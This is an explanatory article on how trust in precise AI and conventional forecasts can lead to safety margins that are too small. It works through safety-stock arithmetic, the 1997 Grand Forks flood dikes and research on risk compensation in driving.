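# When precise AI forecasts lead people to cut safety margins too far

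## How a forecast's error sets the size of a safety margin

A safety margin, or buffer, is the amount people keep beyond the forecast in case it is wrong. It may be stock in a storeroom, fuel in an aircraft's tanks, minutes in a timetable, capital in a bank or height on a dike. The common rules for its size depend on how far the forecasts tend to miss.

Machine learning has made many forecasts more accurate. *Machine Learning for Master Production Scheduling* (Paull, Bubak and Stuckenschmidt, 2025) recounts that in the M5 competition of 2020, where contestants predicted 42,840 series of Walmart sales, machine-learning methods gave significantly better results than the statistical benchmarks. Better forecasts justify smaller margins, which free money, space and time. But an AI system often gives one specific number, stated with confidence, and people who trust it may shrink the margin by more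 than the forecast has improved. This leaves them more exposed to error than they were with the worse forecast. Arithmetic can largely show whether that has happened in a given case.

### The terms

Suppose a hospital storeroom orders bags of saline every Monday for the week ahead. Its software predicts that the wards will use 1,000 bags, which is a point forecast, a single number with no range. The wards use 1,060. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) defines forecast error as the outcome minus the forecast, so the error is 60 bags. Residual error is the error that remains however good the software is, because nobody knows on Monday which patients will arrive on Thursday.

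The storeroom manager can measure the typical spread of the errors from many past weeks by computing their standard deviation, σ. If σ is 100 bags, and the errors average zero and follow the bell curve (the normal distribution), about two-thirds of them are within one σ (100 bags) of zero and about 95% are within two (200 bags).

If the manager orders 1,233 bags, the extra 233 are the safety margin. The protection level is the probability that the margin is large enough, here 99%. The 1,233 is also a quantile forecast, a level that the outcome will stay below with a stated probability. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Here the 90% interval runs from about 835 to 1,165 bags.

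Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If the 90% intervals contain the true figure in only 74 weeks out of 100, coverage is 74% and the intervals are too narrow. Calibration is the broader agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will occur.

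People who are too sure of a number, a bias called overprecision, give intervals that are too narrow. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked 68 business students to forecast sales of phones and tablets and to state how sure they were of being within 5%. Only 6 of the 408 answers implied a wider spread of sales than the true one. Doubling the random variation in the sales history barely changed the spread that the answers implied.

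### Two rules for the size of the margin

The safety-stock rule sets the margin at z × σ, where z is the number of standard deviations of a bell curve needed to reach the wanted protection level: 1.28 for 90%, 1.64 for 95%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. For the storeroom, 99% protection takes 2.33 × 100 = 233 bags. Each additional percentage point of protection takes more bags than the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 76 bags, which the wards will need in fewer than one week out of a hundred.

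The σ in this rule measures the forecast's misses, not the swings in demand, as Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026) stress in *Beyond recency and magnitude*, a study of a consumer-goods company. A hospital that uses 600 bags a week in summer and 1,400 in winter needs little margin if its software predicts both seasons well. A better forecast therefore justifies a smaller margin: if the misses are half as large, half the margin gives the same protection. Planning software has this relation built in. SAP's *Safety Stock Calculation*, a help page for one such product, states, "The more accurate the forecast, the smaller your safety stock can be." A lower error figure in the system therefore shrinks the order without anybody deciding to take more risk.

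The safety-stock rule requires a protection level, which the newsvendor rule calculates from costs. Let cu be the unit cost of a shortage and co the unit cost of a surplus. One more bag saves cu if the wards need it and wastes co if they don't. Adding bags is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected waste, which happens when the protection level reaches cu/(cu + co). *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, applies the rule to a baker who makes bagels for 10 cents and sells them for $1.50. A missing bagel costs $1.40 in lost profit and a surplus one costs 10 cents, so the protection level should be 1.40/1.50, or 93%. With a forecast of 500 and a σ of 80, the baker should make 618 bagels.

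For the storeroom, 99% is the right level if a missing bag costs 99 times as much as a surplus one, for example $99 for an emergency delivery and $1 to store an unused bag. Shortage costs are hard to estimate, and the same chapter warns that managers sometimes avoid estimating them by demanding 99.99%, which requires a lot of idle stock.

### When a better forecast raises the risk

The hospital now installs an AI forecasting system. The supplier reports a σ of 50, half the old figure. The manager puts 50 into the rule and cuts the margin from 233 bags to 116. If the supplier is right, the hospital saves 117 bags a week and protection stays at 99%.

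Suppose, though, that the true σ is 75. The new forecast's error is still a quarter smaller than the old one's, but the margin of 116 bags is only 1.55 times the true σ. About 6% of outcomes on a bell curve fall beyond that point. The storeroom used to run short in one week out of 100 and now runs short in about one out of 17, or about three times a year.

The ratio of the margin to the true σ determines the protection level, so risk rises whenever the margin shrinks by a larger proportion than the true error does. Here the margin fell by 50% and the error by only 25%, so risk rose. This rule holds for any error distribution, not only the bell curve, provided that the new errors differ from the old ones only in scale.

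With the costs above, the weekly bill looks like this:

| Forecast and margin | True σ | Margin | Chance of a shortage | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 100 | 233 | 1% | $267 |
| AI forecast, old margin kept | 75 | 233 | 0.1% | $235 |
| AI forecast, margin fitted to the true error | 75 | 174 | 1% | $200 |
| AI forecast, margin fitted to the reported error | 75 | 116 | 6% | $312 |

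The improved forecast is worth $67 a week to a manager who knows its real error, but it loses $45 a week if the manager believes the error stated in the brochure. Compared with the best choice, keeping the old margin wastes $35 a week and cutting it too far wastes $112. Cutting too far wastes more because a missing bag costs 99 times as much as a surplus one, and the difference would shrink if the two costs were nearly equal.

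### Why organisations underrate the error

A gap between 50 and 75 is not extreme. Chatfield cites a study in which researchers fitted neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, to a standard set of airline data. The standard deviation of the errors was typically about twice as large on data the researchers had held back as on the data used for fitting. The more complicated networks fitted the past better but forecast new data worse. This problem is not limited to neural networks, because an analyst who tries many models and keeps the one that best matches the record also keeps some matches that are due to luck. Chatfield uses an older name for this, the optimism principle.

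Prediction intervals computed from the chosen model also understate its error. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, on R-bloggers, the statistician Rob Hyndman recalls measuring intervals from a common family of statistical models in 2002. Intervals that were supposed to contain 95% of outcomes contained between 71% and 87%. They left out several sources of uncertainty, including uncertainty about which model was right. Some AI systems also give ranges that are too narrow.

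The usual fix is to test on held-back data, but this works less well for large pretrained models. A time series foundation model learns once from a huge collection of series and then forecasts others without further fitting. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) separates direct leakage, where the test series was in the training collection, from indirect leakage, where a closely related series was, such as one from another sensor that recorded the same weather on the same days.

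*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models how a partial leak inflates the scores of language models that forecast past events. Leaked information pulls the forecast some fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, which leaves (1 − w) of the error it would have had without the leak. Because the score uses squared error, a forecast pulled halfway to the outcome gets 75% of the inflation that a full leak would produce. By the same arithmetic, a pull of one-third would make a saline forecast with a true σ of 75 measure as 50.

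How often this happens is less clear. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested in five leading models. They also showed that the usual check, comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff, raised false alarms for four of five models on questions whose answers could not have been in the training data. One way to avoid the problem is to make the forecast before the answer exists, as on the public platform described in *TS-Arena* (2025), which registers forecasts of live data.

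Even a well-run test measures a forecast's error only under the conditions of the test. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) examined conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to widen or narrow intervals until they cover the stated share of outcomes. The intervals covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset when the test cases were drawn at random from the same data, but average coverage fell to between 48% and 75% when the test cases were far from the original conditions.

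Chatfield describes an older case from economics. The statistician David Draper compared ten models that forecast the 1990 price of oil from data up to 1980, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper's analysis attributed only about 20% of the real variance to chance within the selected model, which is the part forecasters normally count. A σ based on that part alone is too small by a factor of more than two.

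Forecasts can also improve, and old errors then overstate the risk. At the consumer-goods company, the forecast errors for 61% of products became both closer to zero on average and less spread out over four years. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues devised a method that drops past errors that no longer represent the current process. In a simulation of the following year, the method met the service target with 5.1% to 22.6% less stock than rival methods.

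The shape of the errors matters as well as their spread, because very large errors are often more common than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much thicker tails than a bell curve with the same σ. If a manager uses the bell curve to set a 99.9% margin, breaches will occur about 0.6% of the time instead of the expected 0.1%. At a 95% target, they will occur about 3.3% of the time instead of 5%, so the margin is larger than needed. A margin based on the bell curve can therefore be adequate for everyday protection but too small at the high levels people choose when a shortage would be serious.

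Products differ in how closely their forecast errors follow a bell curve. In *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (2026), Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña tested 153 products from one company and rejected the bell curve for 30.7% of them. A thick-tailed curve was the best fit for only 6.5%. That may understate the problem, because the researchers had already excluded 21 products whose calculated margin exceeded a month of sales. Paull and colleagues studied 303 products from 17 datasets and also advise against relying on the bell curve.

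Safety margins can also be too small when stock has to last for several weeks. For L weeks, the usual rule multiplies the weekly margin by the square root of L, which assumes that weekly errors partly cancel. *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted* (Prak, Teunter and Syntetos, 2017) showed that they cancel less than the rule assumes, because an error in the estimate of average demand is repeated in each of the L weeks. A firm that forecasts from the average of the last four weeks and waits four weeks for delivery needs a margin about 26% larger than the rule gives. The paper found that traditional methods can leave safety stocks up to 30% too low and service up to 10% below target.

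### When many users share one forecast

Forecast errors can fail to cancel across users, just as they fail to cancel across weeks. If ten hospitals, each with a true σ of 75 bags, share a regional depot and their errors are independent, some will need more than forecast while others need less, and the depot needs about 552 bags to protect the region at 99%. If all ten use the same system and it misses by the same amount everywhere, the depot needs about 1,745. A hospital that runs short then can't borrow from its neighbours, because they are short on the same day.

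Ross, So and colleagues (2026) give a general formula in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. If N users have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the second stays the same. The researchers also gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value did not explain. Pairs of more capable models agreed more closely in that part, and whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

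Agreement among the models helped or hurt pricing depending on the information they received. In a simulated market, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. But when every model received the same false commentary, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline.

Asking several AI systems may not produce independent forecasts. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten forecasting agents built on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those models are several generations old, and the comparison is loose,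 because the human figures come from another study and an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. A safety margin still has to cover such events, though.

### Smaller, or too small

A smaller margin can still be a good one. Large margins cost money and can even reduce safety: saline expires on the shelf, and a wider margin around a tumour exposes more healthy tissue to radiation. Snyder's *The safety stock syndrome* traced excessive stocks to a common confusion over what a shortage probability means, and showed that ordering less than the forecast, known as a negative safety stock, can be rational. The method that Fernández-Palacios and colleagues built for their 153 products produced a smaller margin that still seems to have been large enough. In simulation, it cut average stock by 9.9% with no statistically significant fall in the share of requested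 units that the company delivered, though slightly fewer weeks passed without a shortage.

A margin is too small if it is less than the true σ times the z that the target requires. If the errors do not follow the bell curve, it is too small when shortages come more often than the target allows. Counting shortages is a slow way to check. *Beyond recency and magnitude* reports that checking a 98% target to within two percentage points takes 188 ordering cycles, or three to four years at that company, and barely 15% of its products had errors that stayed comparable for three years or more. For the saline manager, even a 6% chance of a shortage each week leaves a 44% chance that the first 13 weeks pass without one, which would make the cut look like a success.

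Comparing each week's error with the reported σ is a faster check, because every week provides evidence, not just the rare weeks with a shortage. Twenty-six weekly errors are enough to estimate σ with a standard error of about 14%, which is usually enough to distinguish a true σ of 75 from a reported 50. The check provides much less evidence about the far tail. A 99.9% target allows one shortage in about 19 years of weekly orders, so a manager who chooses it has to rely on an assumption about the shape of the error distribution that the storeroom's records cannot confirm.

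## The 1997 Grand Forks flood: a 49-foot forecast and a 52-foot dike

A river town has few records of great floods, just as the saline manager has few records of shortages. In the spring of 1997, Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, which face each other across the Red River of the North, had to choose a safety margin for a great flood. The US National Weather Service had predicted a crest of 49 feet on the local gauge. The towns raised their dikes to 52 feet, and the river reached 54.35 feet. The forecasters used a conventional river model, not AI, but the case is relevant to AI forecasts because the forecast, the margin and the outcome are all on record.

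### From February to April

The Weather Service's first outlook, on 13 February, called the flood potential "severe", which meant a crest at or above the 1979 record of 48.8 feet, but it did not forecast a specific height. A week later the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal flood defences, asked for numerical crests. On 27 February the Weather Service published two: 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49.0 feet if the normal amount did. According to *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the Weather Service's review of the flood, the Corps used these numbers to obtain $8 million for early defences. But many people took 49 feet to be an upper limit, which the earlier outlook had not set.

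The forecast then stayed at 49 feet for more than six weeks. According to the National Weather Service's log of its bulletins, the model's output on 3 April implied a crest well below 49 feet, but forecasters were reluctant to lower the number. A blizzard on 5 and 6 April added one to three inches of water. Because precipitation had now exceeded the normal amount, the Weather Service dropped the condition "with normal precipitation" from its bulletins, but it kept the 49-foot forecast for another week while aircraft surveyed the new snow.

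Grand Forks began sandbagging on 3 April, and East Grand Forks called for volunteers on 10 April. A flood history from the North Dakota Department of Mineral Resources gives the height of the raised dikes as 52 feet, three feet above the higher outlook figure. Then the weather turned. The average temperature went from 9°F on 9 April to 58°F on 18 April, and the forecasts began to climb:

| Date | Forecast crest (feet) | River at the time (feet) |
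|---|---|---|
| 13 April | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| 14 April | 50.0 | 43.7 |
| 16 April, evening | 50.0 to 50.5 | 48.8 |
| 17 April, evening | 51.5 to 52.0 | 50.9 |
| 18 April, morning | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| 18 April, evening | 54.0 | 52.6 |

A temporary dike in Grand Forks failed at about 8 a.m. on 18 April, and others then failed on both banks. About 55,000 people left the area. A fire destroyed 11 buildings in the flooded city. The water damaged 11,000 homes and businesses in Grand Forks and all but 27 homes in East Grand Forks. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* puts the damage around the two towns at $3.6 billion, though the city of Grand Forks later estimated almost $2 billion. Nobody died as a direct result of the flood.

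### How the forecasters arrived at 49 feet

The model started from the snow on the ground and ran 60 days forward. The forecasters assumed a normal spring warm-up and ran one case with no further rain or snow and one with the normal amount. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* acknowledges that they ran no case with more.

The model predicts flow, the volume of water that passes each second. Forecasters convert flow to height with a rating curve, a graph drawn from past measurements of both. When a flood was larger than any in those measurements, the software extended the curve automatically, without an explicit warning.

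By 16 April the forecasters expected a flow of about 110,000 cubic feet per second, and the extended line gave a height of about 50.5 feet. The flow was close to that when the river crested, at 114,000, but the height was 54.35 feet. The National Weather Service's *Hydraulic Analysis in the Grand Forks Vicinity* used a more detailed model to explain the gap of 3.8 feet. The river's bed is almost flat, so at the same flow the water stands higher when a flood is subsiding than when it is building, which accounted for about 2.0 feet. Four bridges held the water back and added 0.8 feet. The forecasters had also missed an early peak in the flow, which accounted for another 0.4 feet, and 0.6 feet remained unexplained.

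In years before 1997, the river at East Grand Forks had stood anywhere between 36 and 40 feet at the same flow of 30,000 cubic feet per second. Even a perfect forecast of that flow would have left a four-foot range of possible heights, which is more than the towns' whole margin.

### What the earlier outlooks had missed by

The agency had published the same kind of outlook for East Grand Forks in 11 earlier springs. The table uses the higher figure from each, which assumed normal precipitation.

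| Year | Outlook (feet) | Crest (feet) | Crest minus outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| 1982 | 42.0 | 37.1 | −4.9 |
| 1984 | 36.0 | 38.2 | +2.2 |
| 1985 | 35.0 | 25.8 | −9.2 |
| 1986 | 39.0 | 37.9 | −1.1 |
| 1987 | 34.0 | 33.1 | −0.9 |
| 1989 | 40.0 | 44.3 | +4.3 |
| 1993 | 37.5 | 35.6 | −1.9 |
| 1994 | 42.0 | 33.0 | −9.0 |
| 1995 | 37.0 | 37.8 | +0.8 |
| 1996 | 44.5 | 45.8 | +1.3 |
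| 1997 | 49.0 | 54.3 | +5.3 |

Across 11 springs before 1997, the outlook missed the river's crest by an average of 3.2 feet in either direction, slightly more than the three-foot margin. Most of the large misses were forecasts that were too high, so a dike three feet above the outlook would have held back the river every spring except 1989. Based on that record, the 52-foot dikes had about a one in 11 chance of being too low. A bell curve fitted to the 11 misses puts the chance at about one in seven. Either risk is high for a town that stands to lose billions of dollars.

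High outlooks had been less reliable than low ones. The four earlier outlooks of 40 feet or more missed by 4.9 feet on average, and the river exceeded two of them. On the fitted bell curve, 99% protection would have required a margin of about 8.5 feet, or a 57.5-foot dike. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only eleven springs, and two dry years with nine-foot misses inflate it, but a margin based on these errors would clearly have been wider than three feet. Outlooks for neighbouring towns were also likely to be too low in the same year. In 1989 the crest came 4.8 feet above the outlook at Wahpeton and 7.3 feet above it at Fargo, both upstream.

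The outlooks given to the public included no error figure. After the flood, the survey team recommended that the forecasting centre use its old outlooks to calculate how likely the river was to rise above the level forecast in a new one.

### How people read the number

The river had equalled or exceeded the higher outlook figure in six of the 12 years, so that figure had roughly an even chance of being too low. Few people understood this. Many of the people the survey team interviewed thought 47.5 and 49 feet were the lowest and highest crests to expect, and others took 49 feet as an exact forecast.

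Roger Pielke, a policy researcher at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, found the same confusion in interviews from May 1997. *El Niño Policy Issues*, part of the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes these interviews. On 8 April the Grand Forks Herald reported that experts were forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest". The decision makers who allowed for error allowed between one and six feet, so some were preparing for 50 feet and others for 55. The textbook puts the true uncertainty at about 10%, or 4.9 feet, based on earlier predictions.

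The 49-foot figure seemed firmer than it was because people heard it from February until the middle of April, and many did not distinguish a long-range outlook from a forecast made with the flood already under way. The figure was also reassuring because it was only 0.2 foot above the 1979 flood, which Grand Forks had survived, and the towns had come through a high river in 1996 without damage. The survey team concluded that the prediction of a record had made people in the area complacent.

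### Why the margin was too small

Many accounts blame how forecasters presented their uncertainty. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, reviewed the whole process from data collection to action and found that forecasters communicated uncertainty poorly and that officials misunderstood it. According to the review, both groups focused on the most likely outcome and gave too little thought to the worst case. Lynn Stauss, the mayor of East Grand Forks in 1997, told the Associated Press that "we relied on that prediction" (MPR News, *Lessons from the flood*, 2007). Stauss thought residents would have prepared better if the forecast had been more precise or if forecasters had stressed its uncertainty.

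The Weather Service replied that its bulletins and staff did generally include qualifications. That is fair, but a qualification doesn't help anyone choose the height of a dike unless it gives the size of the possible error. Users also disagreed about what they wanted instead. Some asked the survey team for a single best estimate, some wanted a range but said they would use only its top value, and some would accept a range only if it was narrow, about two feet from low to high. Judging by the earlier outlooks, forecasters could not honestly have given so narrow a range in February.

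A second explanation is that the towns could not have built high enough in time. The Corps had its own rating curve, which gave 54 feet for the expected flow, but engineers had drafted it for a levee design and did not pass it on. The Corps said it had no reason to trust that curve over the official one until the river passed the 1979 flow on 17 April. It also argued that the towns learned they needed to go higher as early as either agency did. That was on 16 April, when the Corps alerted its crews to raise the levees to 54 feet, and it left the towns two days.

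All the failures seem to have happened with the river between 51.6 and 53.0 feet, so some dikes gave way before the water reached their nominal top. Early snow had insulated the ground that winter and kept it from freezing deeply, so the temporary dikes stood on softer soil. Temporary defences have a height limit elsewhere on the river too. In MPR News' *Battening down in Fargo-Moorhead as possible record flood looms* (2013), Fargo's mayor, Dennis Walaker, said that protecting the city would be almost impossible if the river there went above 44 feet. Fargo's gauge has its own zero, so that figure can't be compared directly with the Grand Forks levels.

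This defence is convincing for the last days but weaker for the seven weeks before them. The record of past forecast errors was available in February, and publishing a range then would have given the towns time to build higher or plan for the dikes to fail. The survey team found that the stepwise forecasts encouraged crews to add "just one more foot" until it was too late to move people and equipment to critical facilities and higher neighbourhoods. Even if nobody could have raised the dikes further, a worst-case forecast would have allowed officials to decide earlier which parts of town to save.

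There is also a dispute about whose job it was to choose the margin. Pielke raised the question in the title of *Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999). According to the textbook, Pielke's analysis recommends that local officials make the decision, that the Weather Service not determine how much risk a community should face, and that towns depend less on forecasts. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (2007) also treats responsibility for using forecasts as a central issue in the case, along with the trade-off between wanting certainty and risking a missed event. Leaving the decision to local officials is sensible, but they can choose a town's risk only if forecasters tell them the size of the forecast error, and in 1997 the towns had to choose without that figure.

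Sixteen years later, people were still building to the forecast. "We have to build to what the National Weather Service says we do," Walaker said in MPR News' *Weather service drops Fargo crest prediction again* (2013).

### Probabilistic outlooks, and the price of a wide margin

In 1997 the Weather Service was already testing a better method on the Des Moines River in Iowa. Ensemble streamflow prediction runs a river model through many possible springs and counts how often the crest exceeds each height. A town can then see, for example, which level the river has a 10% chance of passing (a quantile forecast). The model used on the Red River could not support this method, so the survey team recommended calibrating one that could and extending the new system to the whole country. By 2007 the Weather Service was giving a range of possibilities and phoning emergency managers directly. It had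 also mapped the river bed, installed 20 more gauges and added the bridges to its model.

A probabilistic outlook still leaves the choice of protection level to the town. In spring 2013 the outlook for Fargo was a crest of 38 to 42 feet, and the record was nearly 41. According to the Star Tribune's *Late, lower-than-feared Red River crest at Fargo puts spotlight on forecasting*, the city's director of engineering said that Fargo aims for protection to the 50% level. The 49-foot forecast of 1997 was also at that level, so the height Fargo adds above it still has to cover the whole forecast error. For 2013 the city planned protection to 43 feet, roughly two feet above the record.

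The river peaked at 33.32 feet, according to MPR News' *2013 Flood Season* (2013), nearly five feet below the bottom of the range. A Weather Service official explained in the High Plains Reader's *What flood* that the snow melted so late and so slowly that the ground thawed and absorbed much of the water. The miss left Fargo with more than a million unused sandbags and a bill of about $3 million. It does not prove that the range was too narrow, since even a well-calibrated range sometimes misses.

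Mayor Walaker said the money was not wasted, and rough arithmetic supports this. If a failure costs as much as the $3.6 billion of 1997, then $3 million of defences pays for itself when it lowers the chance of failure by more than one in 1,200. The comparison mixes two cities and ignores 16 years of inflation, but correcting for these would not change the conclusion.

Still, the extra height costs money each time, and in most years it will turn out to be unnecessary. In 1966 the Weather Bureau, as the agency was then called, predicted a crest of 48.5 to 51 feet at Grand Forks, and the river stopped at 45.55. The crest was about half a foot higher than the year before, but flood protection and damage cost about 20 times as much, probably in large part because the towns had built for 51 feet.

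## Do people take more risk when they feel protected?

Investigators of the Grand Forks flood concluded that the forecast had made people in the area complacent. Road-safety researchers study a similar reaction called risk compensation, taking more risk because one feels better protected. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the new stopping distance and leave "only the same relative margin" as before. The margin is the distance or time left over for a mistake. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the field, quotes their argument at the start.

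### Partial offset and full return

The economist Sam Peltzman put forward the best-known version of this idea in 1975. Suppose a new device halves a driver's chance of dying at any given speed. Going faster now adds less risk, so the driver will probably speed up, just as shoppers buy more of something when its price falls. The driver may still end up safer than before, because the extra speed may offset only part of the gain. Peltzman's theory does not predict how large that part is.

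The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), where he argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the population's "target level of risk". In his theory, people accept a certain risk for the benefits of taking it, and they adjust their behaviour whenever the risk they perceive differs from that target. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat. Opening a window cools a room for a while, but the heating brings it back to the set temperature. If Wilde is right, a safety device has no lasting effect on accidents per hour of driving, or per head of population, unless it also changes the target.

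The two theories differ over the size of one number, the share of the expected safety gain that people use up by changing their behaviour:

offset = 1 − (actual gain ÷ gain expected if behaviour had stayed the same)

This offset is the measure in Leonard Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) with the sign reversed. Suppose engineers expect airbags to cut deaths by 25%. If deaths fall by 25%, the offset is 0. If they fall by 12.5%, the offset is 0.5, and drivers have used up half the expected gain. The offset is 1 if deaths do not change and 1.2 if they rise by 5%. Peltzman's theory allows any of these values above 0, while Wilde's requires 1 in the long run.

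Evans describes a large study of pedestrian crossings that found an offset above 1. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but after allowing for that, the risk there was still about twice as high. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel safer, but approaching drivers were not careful enough to justify the feeling.

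### Car safety rules and seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) used data from 1947 to 1972 to project how many people would have died without the rules, and compared this with the number who did. The rules appeared to have had no effect on the highway death rate. Drivers were less likely to die in each crash, but there were more crashes, and pedestrians made up a larger share of the deaths. Peltzman concluded that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

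This result depends heavily on the projection, because any error in the estimated number of deaths without the rules becomes an error in the estimated benefit. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and controlled for more factors, such as car weight and the share of trucks on the road. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the original study "a primitive piece of work" and said that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

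Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test because they start on a known date. Harvey and Durbin studied the British law of 1983 and found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause of these increases. William Evans and John Graham examined 50 US states and found that deaths in cars fell by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7%. The offset for people wearing belts therefore seems small. Leonard Evans puts it between −0.2 and 0.1, where a negative figure would mean that fastening a belt reminds some drivers to be careful. The evidence of harm to people outside the car is weaker, but any such harm matters because they get no benefit from the belt.

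### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. A German analysis predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested this prediction by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. Random assignment prevented careful or reckless drivers from choosing one kind of car.

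The taxis with the new brakes had fewer accidents of some types and more of others, with no net change, so the offset in the number of accidents was about 1. Their drivers also drove faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more near-collisions. But the accidents that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so Evans concluded that total harm probably fell, though by less than expected, which means the offset in harm was below 1.

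The change in driving style is better evidence than the accident count. If accidents are independent of each other, a trial needs roughly 1,400 accidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall. A single taxi company is unlikely to have that many in three years, so the total could appear unchanged even if there was a real benefit.

Other studies of the same brakes disagree. In Oslo, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. But when the US road safety agency, NHTSA, lent drivers instrumented cars for two months, one with anti-lock brakes and one without, the brakes made no significant difference to speed, following time or overtaking. That study used only six cars. Professional drivers, who spend all day on the road and earn more by driving faster, may also have more reason to trade the added safety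 for speed.

Evans and Herman measured the offset most directly. They asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car. When their car had more acceleration, it could cross 0.50 seconds faster, but drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up 74% of the extra margin.

### Roofers in a simulator

*The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* (De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) describes an experiment in which students did roofing tasks in a simulator that mixed real and virtual objects. According to NRCA, the US roofing contractors' association, the students worked with three levels of protection in random order: a hard hat, gloves and knee pads; those plus a harness system to stop a fall; and all of these plus a guardrail. With more protection, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more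 time exposed to a fall, and their risk-taking rose by up to 55%. In Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*, de la Garza explains the result in Wilde's terms, as people returning to a level of risk they find comfortable.

The experiment is good evidence that feeling protected changes behaviour, because the same people did the same work and only the protection changed. It can't show that the protection was useless, since a harness may prevent far more deaths than leaning over the edge causes. A simulator gives no estimate of harm, so nobody can calculate how much of the harness's benefit the extra risk cancels. Students who can't really fall may also behave differently from experienced roofers.

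### Drivers with assistance systems

Modern cars have systems that warn the driver, brake in an emergency or keep a set distance from the car ahead. Partial automation also steers, but the driver must keep watching the road. These systems are more like an AI forecast than a seat belt is, because they usually work and the person has to cope when they fail.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies totaling 1,482 participants. Drivers using partial automation were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, although their mental workload did not change significantly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran a four-week trial with three groups of drivers, reported in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. Distraction with the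 system on increased over time in two groups and was high from the start in the third.

Warnings can make people more cautious or less cautious. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* reports on sensor data from 195,743 cars. Drivers with blind-spot detection sped 9.3% less often than drivers without assistance systems, while those with lane-departure and forward-collision warnings sped 5.3% more often. Both differences grew with time. Ashish Agarwal, one of the researchers, thinks that urgent alarms trigger a reflex while blind-spot warnings leave time to think and learn, but the sensor data cannot confirm this.

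Crash data are needed to judge whether this extra risk outweighs the protection. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, linked police accident reports to every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018. They compared versions of the same model that gained assistance systems in different years. The systems cut single-vehicle accidents by 14%, accidents between vehicles by 11% and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third. The estimated effect on fatal accidents between vehicles was close to zero, with a range from 22% fewer to 28% more.

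These figures already include the effect of any extra risks the drivers took, so the offset for accidents as a whole was below 1. Its exact value is unknown because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the systems would have reduced accidents if drivers had not changed their behaviour. Two of the researchers had also worked on an earlier study, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), which concluded that drivers' reactions reduced the benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes.

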